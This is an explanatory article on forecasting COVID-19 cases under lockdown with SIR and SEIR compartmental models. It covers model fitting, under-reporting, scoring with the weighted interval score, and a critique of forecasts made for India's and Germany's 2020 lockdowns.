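# Forecasting COVID-19 cases under lockdown with compartmental models

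## How does a compartmental model turn case counts into a forecast?

A compartmental model divides a population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and removed, and sets the rates at which people move from one group to the next. From those rates and the number of people in each group today, a computer can calculate the numbers for tomorrow, then for the next day, and so on. Many of the COVID-19 forecasts made for officials in early 2020 came from models of this kind. India and England both imposed lockdowns, legal orders that most people stay at home except for listed purposes, in the last week of March 2020, and officials needed to know how many cases to expect and when.

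### The equations

The simplest version has three groups and takes their initials as its name, SIR. S is the number of susceptible people, I the number currently infected, R the number removed (recovered, dead or otherwise no longer infectious) and N the whole population. The equations give the daily change in each group:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person infects per day when everyone around them is susceptible. When only a fraction S/N of the population can still catch the virus, each infected person causes βS/N infections a day, and the I infected people together cause βSI/N. People leave the infected group at the removal rate γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. Das (2025), in *Prediction of COVID-19 Disease Progression in India*, took that period to be 14 days, so γ was about 0.07. The model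 also assumes that everyone mixes evenly, that nobody enters or leaves the population, and that infection confers immunity, at least for a while.

One case infects β people a day for 1/γ days. The product, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and no control measures are in place.

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and drops out of the second equation:

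dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I = γ(R0 − 1)I

Replacing β with γR0 gives a daily change in infections of γ(R0 − 1)I. Because this change is proportional to I, infections change exponentially, following I(t) = I(0)e^(γ(R0 − 1)t). The epidemic grows if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, an SIR analysis of Germany's first wave, gives median estimates of β = 0.41 and γ = 0.12 per day for the initial phase. These make R0 about 3.4 and the growth rate 0.29 per day, so infections double every 2.4 days. At that rate, a thousand infected people become about 58,000 in two weeks. If β were a tenth lower, the figure would be about 33,000. Small errors in β grow into large errors in the projected number of infections, which is the basic difficulty with every forecast of this kind.

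Exponential growth has to end, and in the model it can end for two reasons. The effective reproduction number Rt is the average number of people one case infects at time t, given immunity, rules and behaviour. In the SIR model it equals (β/γ) × (S/N), and infections rise when it is above 1. Rt can fall to 1 because fewer people remain susceptible, which with an R0 of 3.4 happens once 71% of the population has caught the virus. It can also fall to 1 because β falls, either through a lockdown or because people become more careful by themselves. With the same R0, β must also fall by 71%, and infections then peak with nearly everyone still susceptible.

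Epidemic curves can look much alike through the peak whether cases fall because transmission dropped or because too few susceptible people remain, but a peak due to lower transmission reverses when contacts resume. India's reported cases turned down in September 2020. *Seroprevalence of IgG antibodies against SARS-CoV-2 among the general population* (Murhekar, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) reports that blood surveys found antibodies, a sign of past infection, in 6.6% of people that autumn and 24.1% by the turn of the year. That is far too few for a loss of susceptible people to explain the national peak. But *Modelling the first wave of COVID-19 in India* cites surveys that put past infection above 50% in Delhi, Mumbai and Pune by the end of the wave, so the loss of susceptible people probably did matter there. A severe second national wave arrived in March 2021.

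Many COVID-19 models add a fourth group, E, for exposed people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. In this SEIR model new infections enter E and move to I at a rate σ, so that the latent period averages 1/σ days:

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

R0 is still β/γ, but the delay slows early growth, so a given observed growth rate now implies a higher R0. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) derives the relation R0 = (λ + σ)(λ + γ)/(σγ), where λ is the growth rate. With the German growth rate and removal rate held fixed, adding a latent period of 2.9 days raises R0 from 3.4 to 6.3 without changing the early case curve.

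### Fitting the model to past cases

Modellers cannot observe β directly, so they infer it by trial. They pick values for β, γ and the number of people infected on the starting day, solve the equations, and compare the modelled new cases with the reported ones. They adjust the values and repeat until the difference is as small as possible. To forecast, they run the equations past the last day of data with the best-fitting values.

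Das fitted the model this way with γ fixed at 1/14. He tried many combinations of mean and shape for the generation time (the interval between one person's infection and that of someone they infect), estimated R0 under each, simulated the epidemic, and kept the combination with the smallest average squared gap between modelled and reported new cases. Squared gaps are simple to compute, but Ma criticises them for giving every day equal weight, because the later, larger counts then have the most influence on the fit. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, in which the modeller assumes a probability distribution for the reporting errors and chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable.

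Neither method determines how much past data to use. Ma simulated an epidemic with a known growth rate and fitted it over longer and longer stretches. Short stretches gave erratic growth rates because a few weeks of small counts are mostly noise. Longer stretches gave rates that were increasingly too low because growth was already slowing. Ma concludes that there is no reliable method for choosing the length.

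Early case counts reveal little beyond the growth rate β − γ, and collecting more of them does not solve this problem. The German growth rate of 0.29 fits β = 0.41 with γ = 0.12 as well as it fits β = 0.36 with γ = 0.07. R0 is 3.4 for the first pair and 5.1 for the second, so the two fits give the same forecast for next week but different estimates of how large the epidemic would get without intervention. Modellers therefore take γ from studies of how long patients stay infectious.

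Many teams express uncertainty by keeping many sets of parameter values that fit the past acceptably, running each one forward, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the resulting curves. *A comparison of five epidemiological models for transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in India* (Purkayastha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021) did this with five models, fitting them to data from 15 March to 15 October 2020 and running them to 31 December. The range covers uncertainty about β and γ during the fitting period, but not the chance that β will change afterwards, unless the modeller includes it. A plain SIR forecast keeps β at its last fitted value, although there are several ways to model a lockdown's effect on it.

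### What reported cases miss

Reported cases are infections that a test has confirmed and an authority has counted, and they are always fewer than all infections. The ratio between the two varies widely. *SARS-CoV-2 Sero-Surveillance in Greece* cites a synthesis of 49 national studies that found about 18 infections per reported case, with the middle half of the estimates between 6 and 39. For India, *Estimating the wave 1 and wave 2 infection fatality rates from SARS-CoV-2* compares about 172 million infections by January 2021 with 10.45 million reported ones, or about 6% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because the 172 million covers only adults while the reported count covers all ages.

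Models that give similar counts of reported cases can give very different estimates of total infections. For 31 October 2020, two of the models that Purkayastha and colleagues compared gave 8.2 and 8.5 million cumulative reported cases for India, but 578 million and 59 million total infections, respectively.

If the reported share stays constant, missing most infections does little harm to estimates of growth. When infections double every three days, one tenth of them also doubles every three days. For this reason, *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* (Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues, 2020) found that constant under-reporting leaves R0 and Rt unbiased. Under-reporting does distort forecasts of when susceptible people will run out, because a model that treats reported cases as all infections leaves far too many people in S.

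A changing share of detected infections is worse than a constant one. If infections are flat (Rt = 1) and better testing doubles the share detected over ten days, reported cases grow by 7% a day. With γ at 0.12, a modeller who treats this as growth in infections gets an Rt of 1.6 and wrongly forecasts a new wave.

Pitzer and colleagues measured how changes in testing affect estimates of Rt by simulating an epidemic with known transmission in a population of one million and varying how people were tested. Abrupt changes in the criteria for a test temporarily made the estimates wrong by up to a factor of two. The share of tests that come back positive often jumps when the criteria change, which gives some warning, but it also changes when laboratories add capacity, even though Rt estimates remain accurate. A change in the delay between infection and report is the hardest to detect because it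 biases Rt estimates while the positive share barely changes.

On 12 February 2020 the Chinese province of Hubei adopted new diagnostic criteria, and *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* describes the temporary surge in new cases that followed. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* reports 21,960 clinically diagnosed cases and 29,886 laboratory-confirmed cases in Wuhan, the province's capital, up to 24 February. Anyone fitting the transmission rate β to data from before and after the change had to decide what to count as a case.

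### Forecast, scenario projection, counterfactual

The same equations can answer three different questions, and each kind of answer needs a different test. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional statement about what is expected to happen. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of this kind from dozens of teams, predicting how many cases each state would report in each of the next four weeks. A good forecast should already allow for the possibility of policy changes in that period, such as a governor closing the bars.

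A scenario projection states what would happen if certain assumptions about policy and behaviour held, usually without giving the probability that they will. The German SIR study ran its fitted model forward from 16 March 2020 under no, mild and strict social distancing. At most one of the three curves could come true, but that would not make the other two mistakes. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, point out that the gap between a projection and the eventual data combines the effect of wrong assumptions with the error the model would have made even if they had held.

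A counterfactual estimates what would have happened in the past under a different policy. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) did this for England in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, modelling exponential growth directly instead of using compartments. In their model, cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day at first, 1.06 under voluntary distancing and 0.96 under lockdown. Moving both measures a week earlier reduced modelled confirmed cases up to 1 June 2020 from 158,339 to 40,947, or by 74%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from removing seven days of growth at 1.21, which divides the total by 3.8. The estimate depends on the assumption that people would have responded in the same way a week earlier, when the danger was less visible.

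No one can check a counterfactual directly against data, and estimates differ. Arnold and colleagues assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, so deaths in their model fell by 74%, as cases did. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that locking down one week earlier would have reduced England's first-wave deaths by 47%, from 48,600 to 25,600.

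In 2020 people often blurred these labels. The British advisers quoted in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* complained that people call them all "forecasts". The advisers call a run with today's parameters held constant a "projection", even if it doesn't address a policy question. By that standard, running a plain SIR model forward from its last fitted β also gives a projection, because it assumes that the parameters stay the same.

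### Yardsticks

The most familiar measure of forecast accuracy is percentage error. A forecast of 1,200 cases when 1,000 occur is 20% too high. Some papers use a symmetric version, which divides the gap by the average of forecast and outcome. Percentage errors ignore the forecaster's stated uncertainty, so evaluators also check prediction interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. Good 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. Coverage alone is not enough, because a forecaster can raise it by stating very wide intervals, such as zero to the whole population.

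The weighted interval score (WIS) deals with that by charging for width as well as for misses. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the score of a single interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

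(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × (interval score)] / (K + ½)

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 1,000 cases, one with a 95% interval of 800 to 1,200 and the other with 950 to 1,050. If 1,000 cases occur, the forecaster with the wider interval scores 6.7 and the one with the narrower interval scores 1.7. If 1,300 occur, they score 173 and 268. The narrower interval improves the score slightly when the forecast is right and worsens it much more when the forecast is wrong. For a forecast that is a single number, the WIS is the absolute error.

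The WIS is in units of cases, so it is larger for California than for Vermont and larger in a surge than in a lull, regardless of the forecaster's skill. Evaluators therefore divide it by the score of a baseline forecast to get a relative WIS. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecast Hub's baseline, which uses last week's count as the median for each of the next four weeks and sets its range from that rule's past errors. A relative WIS below 1 means that a model beat the assumption of no change. Many teams failed to do this, although it is an easier test than it sounds.

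### Why cumulative totals flatter a forecast

Whatever the error measure, the result depends heavily on whether the forecast is judged on new cases or on the cumulative total. If a country has reported 1,000,000 cases by the forecast date, and a model forecasts 100,000 more over the next two weeks but only 50,000 occur, the forecast of new cases is 100% too high. The forecast of the cumulative total is 1,100,000 against an actual 1,050,000, an error of under 5%. A forecast of no new cases would also be within 5%, without any skill, because most of the total was already known on the forecast date.

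The Indian comparison by Purkayastha and colleagues shows the same thing with real data. They published each model's projected cumulative cases for the end of October and the end of December 2020, and the difference gives the new cases that the model implied for November and December. All the models in the table are compartmental except the curve fit, which extends the cumulative count using a growth rate that decays over time.

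| Model | Cumulative cases by 31 December (millions) | Error | New cases, November–December (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 10.29 | | 2.11 | |
| Curve fit | 13.34 | +30% | 4.63 | +119% |
| eSIR | 14.85 | +44% | 6.50 | +208% |
| SAPHIRE | 9.26 | −10% | 1.09 | −48% |
| SEIR-fansy | 10.97 | +7% | 2.46 | +17% |

SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy were nearly tied in the published ranking, with average symmetric errors of 2.25% and 2.29% on cumulative cases. For new cases, one model missed about half and the other was fairly close.

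The published average errors also look too low by a factor of two. The paper's formula divides by the average of forecast and outcome, which allows errors of up to 200%, but the text gives a maximum of 100%. The projections are consistent with averages calculated by dividing by the sum instead. For instance, by the printed formula, the curve fit was off by 6% at the end of October, 16% at the end of November and 26% at the end of December, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 6.9% over the whole period.

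Cumulative counts cause problems in fitting as well as in scoring. Each day's total includes all the earlier ones, so the points form a smooth line and the fit looks more certain than it is. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of models of the 2014–16 epidemic, found that the typical uncertainty range for R0 was about 85% narrower when modellers fitted cumulative counts than when they fitted weekly or similar counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues had already warned in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015) that common fitting practices can produce large forecast errors and enough false confidence to hide them.

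## How is a lockdown written into the model?

A plain SIR model holds the transmission rate β constant, so a forecast made just before a lockdown doesn't account for it. To include the lockdown, the modeller has to let β change. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much of the change they estimate from data and how much the modeller has to assume.

### The cost of a small error

Suppose the average infectious period is 7 days, so that γ is 1/7, and a country has 1,000 new cases a day once its lockdown has taken hold. New cases then change at a rate of γ(Rt − 1) a day. If the lockdown has brought Rt down to 0.8, that rate is −0.2/7, and after 56 days the country has 1,000 × e^(−1.6), or about 200 new cases a day. If Rt is 1.1, it has 1,000 × e^(0.8), or about 2,200. With an R0 of 3.4, Rt falls to 0.8 if the lockdown cuts β by 76%, and to 1.1 if it cuts β by 68%, so a modest error about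 the lockdown's effect changes the forecast elevenfold.

It takes a while to tell from case counts which of the two is right. Someone infected today typically has no symptoms for five or six days, then waits a few days before getting a test and a few more for the result. For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates a median delay of 11.4 days between infection and report. Each change in transmission also took about three days, so reported cases lagged behind a change in contacts by roughly two weeks.

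In the example, a forecaster with an 11-day delay has to wait until day 18 to see one week of infections under the new Rt. By then, reported cases are about 820 a day in one scenario and 1,100 in the other, a difference that the usual weekend dip in reporting can obscure. In an earlier version of the German study, *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) conclude that case numbers beyond two weeks depend on future behaviour, so the modeller has to make explicit assumptions about it.

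### Setting the effect in advance

The simplest way to model a lockdown is to cut β once, on the date it starts. The German team used this method for their scenarios of no, mild and strict social distancing, in which β stays at 0.41, halves or drops to a tenth on 16 March 2020. Halving β leaves it at 0.21, still above the γ of 0.12, so infections keep growing by about 8.5% a day. Only the cut to a tenth ends the growth. Moving that cut five days earlier or later changes cumulative cases more than threefold. The team estimated β and γ from past data but assumed the size of the cut.

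A sudden cut in β can also make the case counts misleading. While nearly everyone is susceptible, new infections are βI a day, so halving β immediately halves new infections, even if the number of infected people is still growing. If that number grows by 8.5% a day, new infections return to their previous level in about eight days. Until then, the lockdown looks successful even though it is too weak to stop the epidemic.

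Law, Peariasamy and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the early depleting transmission dynamics of COVID-19*, used a more gradual version for Malaysia, which locked down on 18 March 2020. They estimated β at 0.41 from the weeks before, multiplied it by a fraction z when the lockdown began, and then reduced it by a fixed share p every day:

β(t) = zβ(0)(1 − p)^t

The estimates of z and p come from cases during the lockdown. Two weeks of data gave z = 0.44 and a daily decline in β of 7.8%, while four weeks gave z = 0.39 and a decline of 4.5%. By day 56, β is about 0.5% of its pre-lockdown value in the two-week fit and 3% in the four-week fit. Both are implausibly low for a country where people still lived together and did essential work. β cannot rise in this formula, so a long forecast assumes that the lockdown continues and becomes more effective every day.

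Another problem with the two-week fit is that many of the people confirmed in those two weeks had caught the virus before the lockdown, because Malaysian patients took 5.5 days on average to get from first symptoms to hospital, on top of the incubation period. When Law and colleagues projected 14 days ahead from this fit, their average error was 9.8% for total cases and 38% for daily new cases.

In the eSIR model, one of those Purkayastha and colleagues compared for India, the modeller can specify how the lockdown's effect changes over time. The model replaces β with βπ(t), where π(t) is a transmission modifier. The modifier is 1 before any measures and takes lower values, chosen in advance, for each phase of the lockdown. The fit then estimates β and γ given that schedule. The model can therefore be used on the first day of a lockdown, before any data exist about its effect. But if the schedule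 is wrong, later data can correct only the overall level of transmission.

The estimated reproduction numbers for India show how much the schedule can affect the result. SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy, the other two models in the table, estimate a separate transmission rate for each phase. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Period in 2020 | eSIR | SEIR-fansy | SAPHIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown 1 (25 March–14 April) | 2.12 (1.44–2.16) | 5.03 (5.01–5.04) | 2.54 (2.41–2.74) |
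| Lockdown 3 (4–17 May) | 0.87 (0.59–0.89) | 2.71 (2.67–2.73) | 1.69 (1.46–1.97) |
| Unlock 1 (June) | 0.85 (0.58–0.87) | 1.74 (1.73–1.75) | 1.27 (1.19–1.32) |
| Unlock 3 (August) | 0.79 (0.54–0.81) | 1.25 (1.24–1.26) | 1.16 (1.06–1.31) |
| Unlock 5 (1–15 October) | 0.67 (0.45–0.68) | 0.86 (0.85–0.87) | 1.09 (0.91–1.69) |

In every period, the eSIR interval for the reproduction number runs from about a third below the central estimate to about 2% above it. Multiplying one uncertain number by a series of fixed constants produces this pattern, so it seems that the data set the overall level and the schedule set all the changes. The estimate falls below 1 in early May, although India's reported cases kept rising until September. The model can still follow the past because it lets the infected and removed shares of the population vary randomly around the SIR curve. Its projection of active cases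 rose from mid-October, while the real number fell. A rising projection is also hard to reconcile with a reproduction number of 0.67.

### Letting the data set β

SAPHIRE, which was built for Wuhan, estimates a separate transmission rate for each period instead of following a preset schedule. It is named after its seven groups: susceptible, unreported infectious (A), pre-symptomatic infectious, in hospital isolation, reported infectious, removed and exposed. For India, Purkayastha and colleagues divided the seven months of data into ten periods, one before the lockdown, four for its successive phases and five for the stages of unlocking. For each period, they estimated the transmission rate and the share of infections that get reported, which makes twenty numbers in total.

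SAPHIRE depends on values that the modeller fixes, such as a latent period of 2.9 days and the assumption that unreported cases are 55% as infectious as reported ones. Its estimates of R rise with longer latent and infectious periods. SEIR-fansy uses the same ten periods and case data but different groups and fixed values, and its R for the first lockdown phase is twice SAPHIRE's. SEIR-fansy's interval of 5.01 to 5.04 is therefore a poor measure of the true uncertainty.

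SAPHIRE's formula for R leaves out the share of people still susceptible, so its R of 1.09 for October doesn't mean that infections were growing. With the model's 578 million infections by the end of that month, in a population of 1.34 billion, each case would infect about 0.6 others.

To forecast, the modeller has to choose a transmission rate for a future period. The latest rate is the obvious choice, but here it is estimated from only 15 days of data. This approach also assumes that transmission changes on the dates when the rules change and stays constant in between.

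Change points relax the assumption about dates. In the German study, β shifts up to three times, each time over a few days, and the fit estimates when and by how much. The results line up closely with policy:

| Measure | Estimated change | β after the change | Growth in infections per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Large events cancelled, about 9 March | 7 March (3–10 March) | 0.25 | 12% |
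| Schools and many shops closed, 16 March | 16 March (14–18 March) | 0.15 | 2% |
| Contact ban, 23 March | 24 March (21–26 March) | 0.09 | −3% |

The paper concludes that Germany needed all three steps to stop exponential growth. However, part of the match between the estimated changes in spread and the policy dates was built into the model. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The priors for the three dates were centred on 9, 16 and 23 March, with standard deviations of three days, one day and one day. The priors for β assumed that it roughly halved each time. Wider priors gave consistent results, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model with only two change points fitted almost as well as the one with three (the difference was less than one standard error), so the evidence for a separate effect of the contact ban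 is weaker than the table suggests.

For the same epidemic, *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models* has four change points instead of three, and *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020) questions whether the German measures were effective at all.

The German team suggest treating future policies as further change points and using the sizes of past ones as a guide. The most recent change is always the least certain. For example, *Bayesian inference of COVID-19 spreading rates in South Africa*, which fits a similar model to cases up to 20 April 2020, estimates a reproduction number of 3.28 at first, 0.66 after one change point and 1.30 after another, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.77 around the last estimate. In the earlier example, with 1,000 new cases a day and 56 days to go, the ends of that interval lead to about 400 and nearly half a million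 new cases a day.

### Counting contacts

All of these methods change β as a whole, so they can't represent closing schools while offices stay open. To do that, modellers break β down into contacts in different places. Suppose an average person has ten contacts a day: three at home, three at work, two at school and two elsewhere. Suppose also that every contact carries the same risk and that R0 is 3.4. Closing schools leaves eight contacts and an Rt of 2.7. Stopping everything outside the home leaves three contacts and an Rt of 1.02. If people then have 10% more contact at home because they are shut in together, Rt is 1.12.

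Real models do this by age. A contact matrix C has an entry C_ij for the average number of daily contacts that a person in age group i has with people in group j. Surveys from before the pandemic provide separate matrices for home, work, school and other places. New infections in group i are then

βS_i × Σ_j C_ij I_j/N_j

where the sum adds up the contacts with each age group, weighted by the share of that group who are infectious. To simulate a school closure, the modeller removes the school matrix or shrinks it. The surveys supply the normal contacts and the epidemic data supply β. Whether pupils stay at home or meet somewhere else is an assumption.

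Measured mobility can replace some of that guesswork. *Using mobility data in the design of optimal lockdown strategies* (Dutta, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) models England and France with five age groups and uses Google's records of phone movements to scale the contact matrices for work, school and other settings. For people under 60, contacts at work equal their normal level, times the fraction of usual workplace trips still being made, times a constant for caution, such as keeping a distance. The model is fitted to daily deaths and hospital patients, not reported cases, to estimate that constant and separate ones for people in their sixties and seventies and for those over 80.

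Several of these steps are assumptions. Google published no figures for schools, so Dutta and colleagues set attendance at 10% from the day schools closed. They combined trips to shops, stations, groceries and parks using weights they call arbitrary, and they held contacts at home constant. The caution factor stays the same over time, so the model would miss a change in how close together people stand if they kept making the same trips.

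Mobility data help forecasters because they arrive within days, while changes in mobility take two weeks to affect reported cases. Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about mobility in later weeks. Dutta and colleagues treat future mobility as the government's choice and compute which reductions would best balance deaths against economic costs.

### Measures imposed within days of each other

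A forecaster would ideally know the effect of each measure separately, to predict what happens when a government lifts one. European data from spring 2020 can hardly separate these effects, because governments imposed most of their measures within a few weeks of each other.

Suppose an epidemic has an R0 of 3.5 and an infectious period of 7 days. The government closes schools, orders a lockdown five days later, and Rt ends up at 0.7. The school closure may have cut Rt to 1.75, or only to 2.45, with the lockdown responsible for the rest of the drop. After the lockdown, the epidemic declines at the same rate in both scenarios but is about 65% larger in the second. But if the lockdown in the second scenario took effect two days earlier, because people began staying at home when they heard the announcement, the two curves are identical once both lockdowns are in effect. Reporting delays vary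 by more than two days from one patient to the next, so a modeller cannot distinguish these scenarios using case counts. Deaths are even less useful for this, since they follow infection by about 23 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 days.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, tried to get around this by pooling data from 11 countries. Governments imposed measures in different orders and at different intervals, so if each measure has the same proportional effect everywhere, the differences between countries help to separate the measures' effects. They fitted the model to deaths up to 4 May 2020 because they considered case counts too dependent on testing policy. The model calculates each day's infections as Rt times a weighted sum of earlier infections, a formulation that includes the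 SIR model as a special case. Each country has its own starting Rt, and Rt can change only on the date of an intervention.

"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" (Flaxman et al., 2020) reports that lockdown cut Rt by an estimated 81% (75–87%). It could not identify the effects of the other measures because they were introduced so close together. Using the 81% in a forecast assumes that a future lockdown would work as well as those of March 2020 and that its effect would be immediate.

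Critics who reran the published code objected that the model's structure, more than the data, produced the large effect of lockdown. The model pools the effects of interventions across countries, but allows the last intervention in each country an extra effect specific to that country. In ten of the countries, the last intervention was usually lockdown. Sweden had no lockdown, but its deaths also imply a large fall in Rt, and the model estimates that the ban on public events reduced Rt by 71% there, compared with less than 2% in the other ten countries. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed most of the reduction to whichever measure came last. The change is easy to justify, since Sweden banned gatherings of over 500 people on 12 March and of over 50 on 29 March.

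Flaxman's team answered in Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*. They accept that mandatory measures could not fully explain the pattern in some countries, such as Sweden. They first estimated Rt from deaths as a random walk, which can drift up or down each day, without using the dates of any interventions. Then they tested how well interventions and mobility explained the estimates. Lockdown still had the largest effect, whether or not they included mobility. Dropping mobility barely worsened the fit (by 5 points on their scale, with a standard error of 4), while dropping the interventions worsened it by 566 (standard error 49).

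This addresses one part of the objection, that the original model allowed Rt to change only on intervention dates. It helps less with timing, because the second step uses the same closely spaced dates, so the lockdown's estimated effect can still include the effects of anything else that changed in the same days. Bhatt and colleagues call the confounding a key difficulty and leave a full causal analysis for later.

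Case-based estimates give the team some support. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* puts the reproduction number significantly above 1 just before lockdown in 15 of the 19 European countries that locked down, so earlier measures and voluntary caution had not yet stopped growth in most of them. In Germany, one of the exceptions, the number was already below 1, which conflicts with the German study's conclusion that growth ended only with the contact ban.

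Later data helped more in answering whether lockdowns work than why they work. In *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a blog post about a different critical study, Flaxman argues that after so many second and third lockdowns, the effects were visible to the naked eye. Bhatt adds that separating mandatory from voluntary measures was still very difficult without data on how much people complied.

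More recent work often doesn't separate the effects of individual measures. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimate the combined effect of whole sets of measures over time, and name growing immunity, new variants and the seasons as further complications. Forecasters can use a combined estimate when a government reimposes the whole package, but it is much less useful when only schools reopen.

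## What was forecast for India's lockdown, and what happened?

On 24 March 2020, with 536 cases reported, Prime Minister Narendra Modi ordered about 1.3 billion people to stay at home for three weeks from 25 March. The government extended the lockdown to 3 May, then twice more by two weeks with substantial relaxations, and it ended on 31 May after 68 days. From June the government reopened the country in stages. Daily new cases rose throughout the lockdown and for more than three months afterwards, peaked at more than 97,000 in September, fell through the winter, and then climbed to about four times that peak in the second wave of spring 2021. Modellers published forecasts at each of these stages, and most of them failed, in several cases for reasons that can be found in the models' equations.

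### A forecast from the eve of the lockdown

Das used case counts up to 24 March to forecast 66,224 cumulative cases by 1 May, but India had counted 37,263 by then. He posted the forecast in April 2020 and published it again in 2025 alongside the outcomes.

Das used an SIR model to estimate R0 but made the forecast with a regression, because he considered SIR models good at predicting when a peak will come but less useful for the next few weeks. For each of ten countries, the regression fits a polynomial in time to the logarithm of one plus cases per 100,000 people. It doesn't model infected people, contacts or immunity, so it only extends the trend in past cases.

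| Date | Forecast cumulative cases | Counted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March (last day of training data) | 535 | 536 | 0% |
| 6 April | 3,105 | 4,778 | −35% |
| 15 April | 8,838 | 12,371 | −29% |
| 20 April | 15,792 | 18,544 | −15% |
| 25 April | 29,127 | 26,283 | +11% |
| 1 May | 66,224 | 37,263 | +78% |

The forecast was too low for about four weeks and then much too high. Its daily growth rate fell from 17% in late March to 12% in mid-April, then rose to 16% by 1 May. Nothing about an epidemic with so few cases would cause that rise, so it seems to come from the polynomial. The real count's daily growth rate fell from about 18% in the two weeks after the lockdown order to about 6% in late April.

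Das had said in advance that cases would follow the predicted path for about 14 days, because the people falling ill would have caught the virus before the lockdown. After that, he said, a count below the path would mean the lockdown was working, a count on the path would mean it was not, and a count above the path would mean things had got worse. The count on 1 May was below the path, so he concluded that the lockdown was effective.

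Stating the rule beforehand was good practice, but the verdict depends on the date. By the same rule, the situation had worsened by 15 April, three weeks into the lockdown. The verdict also depends on the estimate of what would have happened without a lockdown, and the paper's own SIR estimates show how uncertain that was. Das estimated R0 at 2.52 from cases between 2 and 24 March. With his removal rate of 1/14, infections then grow at 0.109 a day, and 536 cases on 24 March become about 33,000 on 1 May without a lockdown. India counted more than that, so by the rule the lockdown failed. Adding data up to 4 April raises his R0 to 2.75 and the 1 May figure to about 62,000, so the lockdown counts as a success.

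Neither SIR run is reliable, because cases were growing by about 21% a day in the week before the lockdown, whereas an R0 of 2.52 makes them grow by only 11% a day in the model. Das estimated R0 assuming that an infection takes 5.8 days on average to pass from one person to the next. In an SIR model with γ = 1/14, the average is 14 days, so the same R0 produces much slower growth.

He also read the rise from 2.52 to 2.75 as a sign that things had got worse since the lockdown began. But 4 April was only 11 days after the order, about the median delay between infection and report in the German study, so most of the new cases were probably infected before it. His estimates for individual states were even less reliable. Punjab's R0 was 15.89, with a 95% interval of 4.12 to 149.27, probably because of one man who ignored advice to isolate after a trip to Europe. Gujarat's was 0.98, which means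 an epidemic that isn't growing, but by mid-May Gujarat was one of four states that together had 68% of India's cases.

The slowdown in growth is better evidence that transmission fell. According to *Claim*, a fact-check (Bharadwaj, 2020), the doubling time of cases rose from 4.8 days on 24 March to 10 days a month later and 14 days by 16 May. India was testing many more people by then, which tends to make growth look faster than it is, so the real slowdown may have been larger. We can't tell from these data how much of the slowdown was due to the lockdown order and how much to people's own caution.

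Das sometimes presents 66,224 as a ceiling that cases would stay under if the lockdown worked, which makes it a counterfactual that no case count can confirm or refute. Elsewhere, Das presents it as the number of cases to expect if the lockdown succeeded, and as a projection for that scenario it was 78% too high.

The paper reports an out-of-sample R² of 0.9323, which is the squared correlation between forecast and count on the 19 test dates in the published table. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so doubling every forecast would leave it at 0.93. Cumulative counts can only rise, so almost any forecast of growth will correlate with them. A stricter version of R², one minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the counts from their mean, gives 0.46 for the same dates. The forecast is even less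 accurate for new cases. The regression implies about 9,000 for 1 May, when India reported about 2,400.

### How long would the lockdown have to be?

Within days of the lockdown order, Singh and Adhikari posted an age-structured SIR model built on surveys of who meets whom. In the model, a three-week lockdown was too short to prevent a resurgence, but 49 days was long enough. In *A critique of the Covid-19 analysis for India by Singh and Adhikari*, the physicist Dhar (2020) accepted the mathematics but objected to treating the result as a prediction.

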